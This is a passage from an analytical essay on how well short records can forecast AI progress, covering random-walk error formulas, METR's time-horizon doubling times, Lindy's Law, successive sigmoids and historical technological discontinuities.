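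Hanson's series shares much of this problem, because after 10,000 BC it relies on the same population estimates as Kremer's. For the hunting era he had two earlier estimates: about 10,000 people two million years ago, and about half a million at a date he set at 750,000 BC. Those two numbers alone imply a doubling time of about 222,000 years, nearly the same as the one he fitted, so his hunting growth mode rests on a few rough guesses.

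Even so, errors in the data may matter less to Hanson's forecast than his choice of model. If the true doubling time under hunting were twice as long, the forecast based on that ratio would fall from 1.3 weeks to about 0.7 weeks, but choosing four modes instead of three can change the answer by a factor of about a hundred. Other economists divide the same history differently, and Kremer's theory needs no eras. *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2023) assumes that productivity rises by a constant amount each year instead of a constant percentage, and finds that the amount increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930.

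Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, defended continuous acceleration in the comments on Garfinkel's post. He objected that a model with three separate exponentials should fit better even if it is wrong, because it has more parameters. He also said that it fits the data since 1500, which are comparatively reliable, badly. Garfinkel replied that farming and industrial societies differ so much that a sudden change between them is plausible. He called Hanson's model the neatest alternative to Kremer's, but thought it more likely that growth before the modern period was simply messy.

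Christiano concluded from economic history only that another acceleration might or might not come soon. He considered even that important, because many people assume without much thought that the future will resemble the recent past. A very small sample is enough to refute the claim that growth rates never change, even if it can't be used to predict when they will next change.

### Growth within an era and the arrival of a new one

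Many observations support the inference that training compute will keep growing at its present rate while the current era lasts. From the 98 systems since 2010, Sevilla and colleagues calculated a doubling time of 5.6 months, with a 95% interval of 5.0 to 6.2. Many of those systems are related, so the true margin is wider. But Epoch AI later estimated that compute had grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, which also gives a doubling time of 5.6 months.

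The other inference is that a new era will begin by a certain date. Training compute has had one clear break in 70 years. If breaks occur at random at a constant rate, that is compatible with an average of anywhere from one every 13 years to one every 2,800 years. Counting the large-scale systems of 2015 as a second break narrows the range to between 10 and 290 years, which is still too wide for most purposes.

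Hanson's paper tested his models by fitting them to data up to 1900 and predicting growth over the next century. The model with four modes predicted a 35-fold increase in world output, and the actual increase was 37-fold. His preferred model predicted only a 22-fold increase, mainly because it placed the full arrival of industry in 2060 instead of 2020, although it estimated the industrial doubling time almost perfectly. The Industrial Revolution was well under way by 1900, so the test shows that the models could predict growth within a transition that had already begun. To test whether they can predict a new mode, Hanson would have had to stop the data before industry appeared, when there was at most one earlier economic transition to learn from.

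The scarcity of breaks matters more for longer forecasts. At a rate of one break in 70 years, the chance of a break in the next three years is about 4%, and at the highest rate compatible with that record it is about 21%. A three-year forecast of training compute can therefore rely mostly on growth within the current era. Over 30 years the chances rise to about 35% and 91%, so a forecast that long depends heavily on the rate of breaks, which nobody has been able to estimate.

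### Can case studies do better than statistics?

Some forecasters respond to such small samples by setting statistics aside and examining in detail why each past era began and whether similar causes are at work now. On this view, two cases could be enough if they revealed the same mechanism and there was good reason to think it still operated.

The arrival of deep learning gives some support to this approach. Sevilla and colleagues list what researchers knew before the break. In 2005 a paper described how graphics chips could speed up machine learning, and by 2006 researchers had trained image-recognition networks on them. At a 2009 workshop on speech recognition, researchers called for deep networks. Someone following this work closely could have seen a reason for training compute to grow faster, while data on the 19 systems from before 2010 showed no sign of it. But this was less clear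 at the time than it is in hindsight. In 2008 researchers also used graphics chips to train support vector machines, a rival method, so the new hardware did not by itself show which method would win.

Gundlach and colleagues point out that an innovation whose benefits grow with scale can look ordinary in small experiments, so researchers may need a lot of computation to recognise it. A careful study of the Transformer in 2017 that used only small models could have badly underestimated its importance.

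Small samples also make it hard to identify causes. With only one Industrial Revolution to study, historians can construct several plausible explanations and have few ways to choose between them. Garfinkel describes the historian Robert Allen's account, in which high wages and cheap coal made it profitable for English firms to invent labour-saving machines. Garfinkel also lists seven broad differences between farming and modern economies, including energy sources, education and organised research. Christiano objected that a longer list makes a sudden break harder to explain, unless there is a reason everything on it changed at once.

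A causal explanation is more useful if researchers can check its predictions within the current era, where data is plentiful. For example, Gundlach and colleagues could use many small models to test whether the Transformer's advantage grows with scale, without waiting for another invention like the Transformer. Another example comes from Epoch AI, which found that training runs for frontier language models have lengthened by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, and argues that runs longer than about nine months are not worth the money. On current trends, developers will reach that limit around 2027, with a 90% interval from 2025 to 2029. If training compute is growing fivefold a year and longer runs stop contributing, growth would fall to about 3.6-fold a year, unless developers make up the difference with more chips.

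## How fast do forecast errors grow when the record is short?

Even if no new era begins, progress won't follow its trend line exactly, and forecast errors grow the further ahead we predict. How fast they grow depends on whether deviations from the trend last. Suppose a new model is well above the trend. If much of that was luck, the next models will fall back towards the line. But if developers can build on the advance, growth will continue from the higher level.

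In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) modelled the cost of each of a range of technologies, such as solar panels, transistors and industrial chemicals, as a random walk with drift. Every year the logarithm of the cost changes by a fixed amount, the drift, plus a random shock, and each shock carries over into all later years. On average this model gave more accurate forecasts than a fixed trend line, especially for the near future. Most of their series were too short for a statistical test to distinguish the two models.

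### Deriving the error

Let y be the logarithm of the quantity being forecast. At each step it changes by an average amount μ plus a shock with standard deviation K:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + shock

A forecaster who has seen m steps estimates μ by averaging the m changes. To forecast τ steps ahead, the forecaster multiplies that estimate by τ and adds the result to the latest value.

Nobody can predict the future shocks. The variances of independent shocks add up, so τ of them have a total variance of τK².

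The estimate of μ will also be slightly wrong, because past shocks affected it. An average of m changes has a variance of K²/m. The forecaster repeats the same mistake at each of the τ steps, which makes it τ times as large and multiplies its variance by τ², giving τ²K²/m. Since past and future shocks are independent, the total is

error variance = K²(τ + τ²/m)

The two terms are equal when τ = m, which means the forecast horizon equals the length of the record. In shorter forecasts, most of the error comes from future shocks, and the typical error grows roughly with the square root of the horizon. In longer forecasts, most of the error comes from uncertainty about the rate, and the typical error grows almost in proportion to the horizon.

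The forecaster also has to estimate K from the same m steps, and a short record may, by chance, vary less than usual. To allow for this, Farmer and Lafond replace the normal distribution with Student's t, which has wider tails. A 95% range then extends 2.14 standard deviations either way when m is 15 and 3.18 when m is 4, compared with 1.96 under the normal distribution.

The changes in a series add up to the last value minus the first, so under this model the estimated rate depends only on the two endpoints. For METR's trend up to o3, the endpoints are GPT-2 and o3, and the AI models in between only help to estimate the noise. If GPT-2's time horizon were half a second instead of three seconds, the estimated growth rate would rise by about 20%, compared with about 13% for a line fitted to all the AI models.

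### Testing the formula on technology costs

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula with hindcasts, which forecast past values using only the data available before them. They started with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. From each point in a series, they used the five most recent yearly changes to forecast costs up to 20 years ahead, which produced 6,391 forecasts. They then divided each error by the estimated noise for that technology, so that they could compare errors across technologies as different as DNA sequencing and beer.

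The errors grew with the forecast horizon much as the formula predicts, but the average squared error was about twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond attribute this to correlation between the noise in neighbouring years. In their corrected model, each year's change includes that year's shock plus θ times the previous year's. When θ is positive, a shock moves the next year's change in the same direction. Over a long forecast, this multiplies the error variance by about (1 + θ)²/(1 + θ²) for the same amount of year-to-year noise. A θ of 0.63 matched the hindcasts best, and it multiplies the variance by about 1.9.

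They chose that value of θ to fit the errors it was supposed to explain, which is a weakness. When they estimated θ directly from the cost series, the weighted average was only 0.25, too low to account for the errors. Still, a single value could easily have failed to fit, and this one matched the errors well at almost every forecast distance from 1 to 20 years.

The hindcasts also relied on some hindsight. Farmer and Lafond left out 13 technologies that showed no clear improvement over the whole record, including nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. A forecaster at the time couldn't have known which ones to leave out. Among the technologies they kept, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast over long horizons, although they had too little data beyond 11 years to be sure of the size of this bias.

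Earlier, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues ran hindcasts on 62 technologies in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), using fitted trend lines instead of a random walk. The square root of the logarithmic error grew steadily, by about 0.025 a year, so the logarithmic error grew at an increasing pace. In their forecast for home solar electricity, which used data up to 2009, the expected error was a factor of two for 2020 and about five for 2030. Measured in doublings, the error grew from one after 11 years to about 2.4 after 21.

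Forecasting from the long-term trend line also produces sizeable errors at short range. Solar costs had recently risen above the line, so the forecast dropped sharply in its first year. A random walk forecast avoids this by starting from the latest observation, which is an advantage unless that observation is unreliable.

### A four-year forecast

To see how much the length of the record matters, suppose each step is half a year, the noise K is 0.5 doublings per step, and the forecast is for four years ahead, so τ = 8. Variances are in squared doublings.

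| Past steps (m) | Variance from future shocks | Variance from the estimated rate | 95% range, either way |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 (two years) | 2.0 | 4.0 | about 220-fold |
| 15 (seven and a half years) | 2.0 | 1.1 | about 13-fold |
| Unlimited | 2.0 | 0 | about 7-fold |

If the central forecast is a time horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, 15 past steps give a range from about 12 hours to just over a working year. Four past steps give a range from 45 minutes to more than 18 working years, which is useless for most purposes. Much of that width comes from estimating the noise from only four observations. Knowing that K was 0.5 would narrow the range to about 28-fold. Even if the growth rate were known perfectly, future shocks alone would leave a range of about sevenfold either way.

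If shocks are as strongly correlated as in the technology data (θ = 0.63), the 13-fold range widens to about 32-fold. This correction is only approximate for records this short.

The assumed noise may also be too low. In Farmer and Lafond's data, technologies that improved faster were noisier, with the noise K roughly equal to 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement, both in natural logarithms. A seven-month doubling time is a rate of about 1.19 a year, faster than any technology they studied. The fastest was DNA sequencing, whose cost halved about every ten months, a rate of 0.84. Applying the relationship to AI is itself an extrapolation, but the two curves they fitted would imply noise of about 0.6 to 0.9 doublings per half-year. With 15 past steps and uncorrelated shocks, the four-year range would then be between 20-fold and more than 100-fold.

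### A long record or a recent one

According to the formula, longer records give smaller forecast errors as long as the growth rate stays the same. Farmer and Lafond found that their errors fell as they lengthened the fitting window from 4 to 16 years, by about as much as they would if growth rates were constant. They concluded that the longest window was best, although fewer than a third of their series were long enough to test windows beyond 16 years.

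If the rate has changed, older data pull the estimate towards a rate that no longer applies. Suppose the current rate differs from the 15-step average by δ doublings per step. A forecast based on the long record will then be off by τδ on average, in addition to its random error. The long and short records do equally well when

K²/15 + δ² = K²/4

With K at 0.5, this gives a δ of about 0.21 doublings per half-year, however far ahead the forecast reaches. If the rate has changed by less than that, a forecaster does better to use all 15 steps, even though the older ones reflect a slightly different rate. K is also harder to estimate from only four steps, which this comparison ignores and which further favours the long record.

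The growth rates that METR published in January 2026 differ by much more. The doubling time is 196 days when measured since 2019 and 89 days when measured since 2024, which is 0.93 and 2.05 doublings per half-year. Over four years these rates give about 7.5 and 16.4 doublings, so the choice of starting date changes the central forecast by a factor of about 500, more than the 220-fold margin from the shorter record in the example.

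With the noise assumed in the example, chance alone would usually produce a gap of only about 0.2 doublings per half-year between the two rates. The actual gap is 1.1, so either the rate has changed or the noise is larger than assumed. Choosing 2024 as the starting point after looking at the chart also makes a large gap more likely.

### Why a close fit is weak evidence of accuracy

Ge and colleagues say METR interprets the R² of 0.98 for its trend line as strong evidence of exponential growth. But a high R² is easy to get when both quantities on a chart trend over time, as release dates always do.

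Clive Granger and Paul Newbold introduced the idea of spurious regression in 1974. If two unrelated series each follow a random walk, a regression of one on the other will often find a relationship that looks statistically significant. This happens because the usual test assumes independent errors, but a random walk that has wandered upwards tends to stay there for a while. Even a random walk with no drift can look like a trend. A straight line fitted to one accounts for a little under half its variation on average, however long the series is.

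The growth in METR's time horizons is too large for a random walk without drift to explain. With noise of 0.5 doublings per half-year, such a walk would typically move by slightly less than two doublings in six years, while time horizons grew by more than 11. The trend is real, but its R² doesn't show how accurately anyone can extend it.

Suppose that time horizons follow a random walk for 15 half-year steps, doubling every seven months on average, with the same noise. A straight line fitted to the result will typically have an R² of about 0.98, with points about half a doubling from the line. METR's chart looks like this, but so would a chart of a fixed trend line with independent scatter of half a doubling. Four years ahead, the 95% range extends about 2.7-fold in either direction if the trend line is fixed, and about 13-fold in either direction if progress is a random walk.

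The underlying growth rate is also less certain under a random walk. If the deviations from METR's trend line were independent, the margin of error on the doubling time would be about two weeks. But if they accumulate, with noise as large as in the example, the record from GPT-2 to o3 is compatible with an underlying doubling time of about five to nine months. METR has still measured the average growth over those six years well, but it is uncertain how much a run of good or bad shocks, which may not recur, raised or lowered that average.

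Nagy and colleagues tested six formulas for technology costs. One, by the economist William Nordhaus, uses both the date and cumulative production. It fitted past costs well, but its forecasts had such large and inconsistent errors that the researchers dropped it from the comparison.

### Pooling many short records

A forecaster with a short record can borrow information from other records. *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning* (Erdil and Sevilla, 2023) does this with 435 machine-learning benchmarks, using results up to November 2021. None of the benchmarks had more than 13 improvements on its previous record. The paper uses a random-effects model, which lets the typical size of an improvement vary between benchmarks but assumes that these sizes come from a common distribution. For a benchmark with only two or three improvements, the estimate of this typical size stays close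 to the average for all benchmarks, and it moves towards the benchmark's own history as more data become available.

One study left out the last improvement on each of 254 benchmarks and used a model to predict its size. The average error was 16.9%, compared with 24.0% for always predicting no change. Predicting no change is a low bar, because every result left out was an improvement. The test also didn't require the model to predict when the improvement would happen, which is what most AI forecasters want to know.

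Erdil and Sevilla had longer data series for speedrunning, in which players try to finish a computer game as fast as possible. They used 25 categories with at least 50 world records each. When they started predicting after the third record in each category, the pooled model had an average error of 3.29%, compared with 3.54% for models fitted to each category separately. When they started after the 20th record, the two methods did equally well. Pooling therefore helps most when each series is short, as in AI.

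Even with pooling, the top of the 95% range for the size of the next benchmark improvement is about 54 times the bottom. Erdil and Sevilla therefore concluded that sudden large improvements were unlikely but possible. They also couldn't model trend breaks, because only a few of the speedrunning series had one and none appeared to have two.

Combining different methods of extrapolation helps less when the methods make similar errors. Wright's law predicts costs from cumulative production instead of the date, but Nagy and colleagues found that production usually grows exponentially over time, which makes the law almost equivalent to a time trend. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that the two methods' forecast errors usually had the same sign and a similar size. An AI forecaster who extrapolates from both training compute and release dates should also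 expect similar errors from the two methods while compute grows exponentially.

### How AI measures differ from technology costs

In the random walk, every surprise is lasting, but some of the variation in time horizons is measurement error. A model that scores too high because the tasks happen to suit it does not make its successors better. METR's factor-of-two margin for a single horizon corresponds to a standard deviation of about half a doubling, roughly the typical distance between a model and the trend line. Models share much of this error, so it probably can't account for all of the scatter, but it could account for a good part.

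This is a strong argument for trusting the trend more than the random walk suggests. Temporary errors tend to reverse at the next step, which makes θ negative. If θ were −0.5, the range in the example would shrink from about 13-fold to about fourfold. Estimating θ from AI data alone would be difficult. Farmer and Lafond's technology series were often 15 or 20 years long, and in 8 of the 53 the estimate was 1 or −1, an implausible extreme.

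A series of record-setting models also differs from a series of costs because costs can rise or fall, while a record can't fall. It may stay flat for months and then jump when a developer releases a new model. Farmer and Lafond's formula assumes evenly spaced steps and normally distributed shocks, which fits yearly average prices better than irregular releases.

The units used to measure AI progress are also less dependable. Farmer and Lafond describe the lack of a constant unit as a problem throughout technology forecasting. A television set, for example, changes far more from decade to decade than a kilowatt-hour of electricity. Nguyen and Fithian found that AI tasks barely get harder as the time they take people rises from about 2 to 30 minutes, so steady improvement could look like a burst of progress as models pass through that range. That burst would be treated as noise in the formula.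 Nobody can yet check for similar irregularities among tasks that take people weeks or months.

AI's own record also provides few opportunities to test forecasts. With 15 half-year steps, and five of them used for fitting, an analyst can make 55 hindcasts. Only three of these cover a four-year horizon, and they share six of their eight steps. *The Customer Is the Builder* includes a simpler check, which fits the trend to models released before coding agents took off and compares it with later ones. The paper acknowledges that this cannot validate the future path.

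Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts included technologies whose rate of improvement changed partway through, so the measured errors already allow for some trend breaks. They found such breaks were not large or common enough to make forecasting impossible. Applying their error estimates to AI means assuming that its growth rate changes about as rarely as the rates for chemicals, household appliances and computer hardware.

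## How long should a trend be expected to last?

Forecasters have to estimate separately how long the present growth rate will hold, because formulas for forecast error don't cover it. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander argues that a forecaster who doesn't understand what drives a trend should expect it to last about as long again as it already has. He thinks the best forecasts come from understanding those causes. People who expect AI progress to slow down often point out that every exponential eventually becomes a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that starts like an exponential and then levels off. Alexander agrees, but replies that this doesn't help predict when the curve will level off.

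Alexander calls this Lindy's Law and illustrates it with geysers. Somebody who knows nothing about geysers might walk past one that last erupted 100,000 years ago. It almost certainly won't erupt in the next hour, because that would mean the walker had happened to arrive in the last hour of a cycle more than 100,000 years long. If it last erupted ten minutes ago, another eruption within the hour is quite likely.

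### Deriving the rule

The argument goes back to J. Richard Gott, a Princeton astrophysicist who published it in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993). He had thought of it in 1969 while visiting the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old. He saw nothing special about the timing of his visit, so he gave it a 50% chance of falling in the middle half of the Wall's existence. In that case, the Wall's remaining life would be between one-third and three times its current age, or 2⅔ to 24 years. It came down 20 years later.

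The same reasoning gives a formula. Suppose a trend is T years old and will last D years in total. If the present is a random moment in its life, the fraction that has already passed, T/D, is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The trend ends within the next s years if D is less than T + s, which is the same as T/D being greater than T/(T + s). Therefore

chance of ending within s years = 1 − T/(T + s) = s/(T + s)

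Alexander dates the current AI trend from 2019, which makes it seven years old and gives it a 2/(7 + 2), or 22%, chance of ending within two years. The chance that a trend ends within a further period equal to its current age is one half, so its median remaining life equals its age. The 95% range for remaining life runs from 1/39 of the trend's age to 39 times its age, which for a seven-year-old trend is nine weeks to 273 years.

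Alexander writes that the trend should continue for another seven years "on average", but seven years is only the median. The mean is infinite, because the chance of lasting another s years falls so slowly that extremely long durations dominate the average. Ord (2023) points out in *The Lindy Effect* that the mean and median remaining life can't both equal the trend's current age, so a forecaster has to choose which one does. If the mean does, a trend of age T has a (T/(T + s))² chance of lasting another s years. A seven-year-old trend then has a 40% chance of ending within two years and a median remaining life of only 2.9 years.

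### How the start date changes the answer

The formula needs only one input, the trend's age, and Alexander acknowledges that 2019 is a somewhat arbitrary starting point.

| Start of the trend | Age in 2026 | Chance of ending within two years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1956, the workshop that founded AI as a field | 70 years | 3% |
| 2012, AlexNet | 14 years | 12.5% |
| 2019, GPT-2 | 7 years | 22% |
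| September 2024, the first reasoning models | about 2.1 years | 49% |

Alexander measures a trend's age from the last time it changed shape, so these dates reflect different views about when the current trend began. Anyone who thinks reasoning models changed the pace of progress has to measure its age from 2024.

If a trend's median remaining life equals its age, the median number of future doublings equals the number so far. METR's doubling time of 196 days, measured since 2019, gives about 13 doublings in seven years. Its doubling time of 89 days, measured since the start of 2024, gives about 11 doublings in two and three-quarter years. The choice of start date therefore affects when the doublings arrive much more than how many to expect. Under this rule, a forecaster who uses the faster rate can't also assume that it will last for seven years.

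The rule also doesn't predict whether growth will speed up or slow down when a trend ends. In 2010, when the trend in training compute was 58 years old, the rule would have put the chance of a change within two years at about 3%. The rate did change, and growth sped up. One surprise is not enough to refute a 3% forecast, but it does show that a 22% chance of the trend ending includes the chance of a speedup as well as a slowdown.

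### When does the rule apply?

The physicist Caves (2000), in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, argued that Gott's reasoning works only for someone who doesn't know how old the thing is. Learning its age rules out shorter total durations but should not otherwise change a forecaster's expectations. Gott's formula also requires the forecaster to have no idea of any time scale on which the thing might end.

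Applying the rule while ignoring a known time scale gives absurd answers. A woman celebrating her 50th birthday would have a one in three chance of living past 150. The journal Nature, which was 123 years old in 1993, had a 50% chance of lasting another 123 years under the rule. Caves calculated that if an established journal faces a constant risk of closure, with an average remaining life of 60 years, its chance of lasting that long is 13%. A compromise in which the risk falls as the journal gets older gives 31%.

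Gott (2007), in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, defended the rule with tests. Of 44 New York shows that were running on the day his 1993 paper came out, 40 had closed, all within his 95% range. The range was also right for 295 of the 313 world leaders then in office and wrong for 17, with one case undecided. This is close to the expected 95%, but the range's upper limit is 39 times the current age, which few shows or politicians could exceed. Caves proposed a harder test, offering to bet $1,000 on each of six dogs over ten years old, at two to one in Gott's favour, that it wouldn't live to twice its age. Gott replied that the formula works for a random dog but not for the oldest dogs in a group, which are special by definition. He also wouldn't use it at a wedding to predict how long the marriage will last, because the guests have come specifically to see it begin.

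The AI trend may be special in a similar way. Forecasters study it because it has been unusually fast and persistent, and they might have ignored a trend that had already stalled. They also know something about its time scales. Training runs can't keep getting longer for many more years, and budgets can't grow 3.5-fold a year indefinitely. Alexander accepts that such knowledge should override the rule. He objects to people who offer no model of AI progress but still expect it to level off soon.

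Ord gives the rule a better foundation, which doesn't assume that the trend is observed at a random moment. Suppose a trend has the same chance of ending every year, but nobody knows what that chance is, and every value up to some maximum initially seems equally likely. Each year that the trend survives is evidence against the higher values. Once it has lasted T years, and T is much longer than a trend with the maximum chance of ending would be expected to last, the chance that it survives another s years is again close to T/(T + s). This estimate rises with the trend's age because observers have more reason to think that the yearly chance of ending was low all along, not because that chance has fallen.

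Ord's version also covers rising risk. If the risk grows in proportion to the trend's age, T/(T + s) is squared, and the chance of ending within two years is again 40% for a seven-year-old trend. If the risk grows exponentially, as it does for people in old age, a longer past does not imply a longer future. This is a serious possibility for AI, because each extra year at the current pace requires several times as much money as the last. It is unclear whether the risk of a slowdown rises as steeply as the spending, but if it does, Lindy's Law is the wrong default.

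### Premature predictions of levelling off

To support his argument, Alexander lists forecasters who predicted too early that a trend would flatten into a sigmoid. The United Nations repeatedly projected that declines in countries' birth rates were about to level off, but they continued at the same rate. Official forecasts of solar power predicted year after year that installations would level off, but installations kept growing. His third example is a 2026 paper from Wharton that fitted a levelling curve to METR's time horizons shortly before a new model's time horizon came out well above the curve.

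He also gives an example of a trend that did level off. The airspeed record rose through several generations of engines, from propellers to turbojets and ramjets, and then stayed at about 3,500 km/h because governments and companies had too little reason to pay for anything faster. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, tracked this record from 1903 to 1976. The record rose by an average of 16 mph a year until 1956, when a British jet, the Fairey Delta 2, set a new one, and by 129 mph a year after that. Under Lindy's Law, the trend would have had a 3% chance in 1976 of ending within two years if it began in 1903, or 9% if it began in 1956. It ended that year, and the 1976 record still stands.

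Alexander chose cases in which people had wrongly expected a trend to flatten, so his list shows that people make this mistake but not how often. A sceptic could make the opposite list, including anyone who expected Spain's pre-2008 economic growth to continue through the following decade.

Counting failed forecasts further exaggerates the case for expecting a trend to continue. Suppose a trend lasts for 20 years. Someone who predicts every year that it is about to end will be wrong 19 times, and someone who always predicts that it will continue will be wrong once. The 19 errors all come from one trend, so they are closer to one observation than to 19. The single error may also be more expensive, for example if a company has just built factories to meet demand that never arrives.

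A fair test would choose the trends before looking at what happened to them. Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts come closer to this than Alexander's list does. Their long-range forecasts were slightly too optimistic, which mildly supports the view that trends flatten.

### Can successive sigmoids add up to an exponential?

A trend can outlast the technologies that produce it. Suppose a new technology arrives every nine years, and each follows a sigmoid that levels off at ten times the performance of the previous one. On a logarithmic scale, performance then rises in steps of equal height and width. Over many steps, this looks roughly like a straight line, with a doubling time of nine years divided by log₂ 10, or about 33 months.

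Burg and Ausubel (2021), in *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density*, found roughly this pattern in chips made by Fairchild and Intel between 1959 and 2013. They fitted a sum of sigmoids to the highest number of transistors per square millimetre each year, and six waves matched the data best. In each wave, density rose about tenfold in around six years and then barely changed for at least three. When they fitted exponentials instead, the doubling time from 1973 onwards was 33 months. A forecaster in the middle of a rise would have measured a doubling time of about 22 months, and one in a flat period might have thought that Moore's law was over.

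The number of waves is uncertain. Burg and Ausubel also fitted two waves, which did better than plain exponentials but not as well as six. Their statistical test penalises the extra parameters, but they found the waves by deliberately looking for flat stretches. The flat stretches might also partly reflect Intel's product cycle, with rivals moving ahead while Intel stood still.

Defenders of the AI trend can likewise argue that each method may run out, as ever-larger training runs might, but another takes over, as reasoning models did in 2024. But nothing guarantees that the next method will arrive on time, and in aviation it never did.

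Chips did better, with gaps of between 6 and 11 years between the midpoints of Burg and Ausubel's six waves. If waves had arrived at random at the same average rate, there would have been about a 60% chance of at least one gap of more than 15 years. The even spacing is only weak evidence of a regular process, but there is a plausible cause. *The real cost of sequencing*, a paper on the economics of reading DNA, notes that the chip industry used Moore's law to plan its research and development. Companies that expected density to double on schedule had a reason to start work on the next technology before the current one reached its limits. AI developers also have strong incentives to look for replacements early, but suitable replacements may not exist.

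The argument is stronger when many small improvements overlap, because a delay in one hardly affects the total. When there are only a few large ones, a single delay can cause years of stagnation. Gundlach and colleagues' finding that two innovations produced most of the measured algorithmic progress up to 2023 therefore weakens the case that progress will continue smoothly, though it doesn't mean the next large innovation will be late.

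### How often do technologies jump?

A trend can also end with a sudden jump. AI Impacts looked for past examples to judge how likely one is in AI, and measured each jump by how many years early it came. Suppose a record of 600 units has been rising by two units a year, and five years later someone reaches 800. That is 100 years of progress in five years, so the jump counts as 95 years. AI Impacts calls a jump large if it is at least 100 years, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point obviously departs from it.

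The researchers examined 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology and found 88 jumps of more than ten years. Only 14 were both large and robust, and ten events produced all of them. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, lists the events:

- the Pyramid of Djoser
- the steamship Great Eastern
- the first and second transatlantic telegraph cables
- the first non-stop transatlantic flight
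- the George Washington Bridge
- the Paris Gun, a German long-range cannon of the First World War
- nuclear weapons
- the first intercontinental missile
- a superconductor discovered in 1987

Twelve of the 38 trends (32%) had at least one large, robust jump. The researchers treat their figures as a loose upper bound for technology in general, because they started with technologies that they or other people suspected of having made such a jump. AI Impacts (2019) describes the resulting set as "heavily skewed" towards large jumps. Nuño Sempere drew up his own list of 50 technologies for *A prior for technological discontinuities* and estimated that about four, or 8%, would turn out to have a large, robust jump. He thought even that might be too high.

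Four of the ten events also overlap, because they come from three closely related measures of how fast people, messages or weapons could cross the Atlantic. And the size of a jump depends on the curve used to extend the earlier trend. The Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of the trend if ship sizes were growing exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years ahead on a steeper curve that fitted the earlier warships better.

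A forecast for AI based on these counts depends on whether jumps are counted per year or per record. Large, robust jumps occurred in about 0.1% of the years in each trend, which implies a 0.2% chance of one over two years. But they made up 1.4% of new data points, so if AI sets six or seven records in two years, as it did on METR's chart in 2024 and 2025, the chance is about 9%. The two figures are so far apart partly because some of AI Impacts' trends go back thousands of years with very few records.

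Measuring jumps in years of progress makes them almost impossible to find in a trend as fast as AI's. At a doubling time of seven months, even a ten-year jump would be about 17 doublings, or more than a 100,000-fold increase. o3 has a time horizon of 110 minutes, so a model that far ahead of it would have a horizon of more than a century of working time. The two AI trends in the study were smooth by this standard. Chess programs made no ten-year jump between 1984 and 2018, and AlexNet was only a few years ahead of the trend in image recognition, which was based on just two years. Yet training compute began growing faster around the time AlexNet appeared, so the absence of a jump did not mean that the old pace continued.

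Changes in the growth rate are more relevant to AI, and the study found them in more trends than it found large, robust jumps. Grace counted 15 of 38 trends in which progress sharply changed pace at least once, and in 14 of those a change coincided with a jump of some size. She described this as a quick observation that needed checking. If it holds, a sudden jump in AI would be a reason to expect faster progress afterwards, rather than a return to the old rate.

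## Can the data tell steady growth from a plateau or an acceleration?

Grace could count changes of pace in past technologies because later data showed which changes had lasted. AI forecasters have to judge from a few recent models whether the pace has changed. Some conclude from nearly the same data that growth is steady, others that it is speeding up, and others that it has begun to level off.

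In January 2026 METR published doubling times for three different starting dates, using both its original tasks and the enlarged set.

| Models released since | Original tasks | Enlarged set | Yearly growth, enlarged set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 197 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

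The ranges are METR's confidence intervals, which it gave for only three of the six figures.

Choosing a window assumes something about whether and when the growth rate changed. A forecaster who extends the line from 2019 assumes that growth has had one underlying rate for seven years. Extending it from 2024 assumes that the rate changed around then and has been constant since, so older models can't help estimate the current rate. The windows also overlap, so the fast rate since 2024 doesn't independently confirm the faster rate since 2023.

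Doubling times that are shorter over shorter windows are a sign of acceleration, but a single jump can produce them too. On the enlarged set, the time horizon rose from 5 minutes for GPT-4o in May 2024 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. That is six doublings in 560 days, or one every 93 days. If reasoning models brought a one-off gain of one doubling, the underlying pace was one doubling every 112 days. The one-off gain would have to be three doublings, or eightfold, for the underlying pace to roughly match the long-run rate.

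The same ambiguity affects individual companies. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* argues that a one-time jump could explain the progress of Anthropic's public models, but that including its unreleased models points to a lasting acceleration. In November 2026, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving almost twice as fast as before, but cautioned that the baseline period may have been unusually slow (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026).

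The measured growth rate also depends on the choice of tasks. METR did not retest the three models from before 2023, so its 197-day figure combines old measurements with new ones. Between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, the time horizon doubled 5.7 times on the original tasks and 6.5 times on the enlarged set. The enlarged set shows faster progress mostly because it lowers GPT-4's time horizon from 5.4 to 3.5 minutes, which accounts for about four-fifths of the difference. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones, and considers the enlarged set an improvement overall.

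Estimates of the current pace also change as new models arrive. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025 so far. METR later calculated a shorter doubling time than either, 89 days, for the whole period since 2024. Later figures from METR's results file, quoted in *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard*, are about 188 days for the whole record and 129 days since 2023.

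### Has growth passed its inflection point?

Ge and colleagues argue that a plateau fits METR's data about as well as continued exponential growth. They fitted a sigmoid to the 15 record-setting models on their list, using an equation equivalent to

horizon = γ / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Here γ is the ceiling, k sets how steeply the curve rises, and t₀ is the inflection point, when the horizon grows fastest in minutes per month. They estimated that t₀ was 6 June 2025, eight months before the date of their paper. METR had also fitted a sigmoid, but its inflection point was far in the future.

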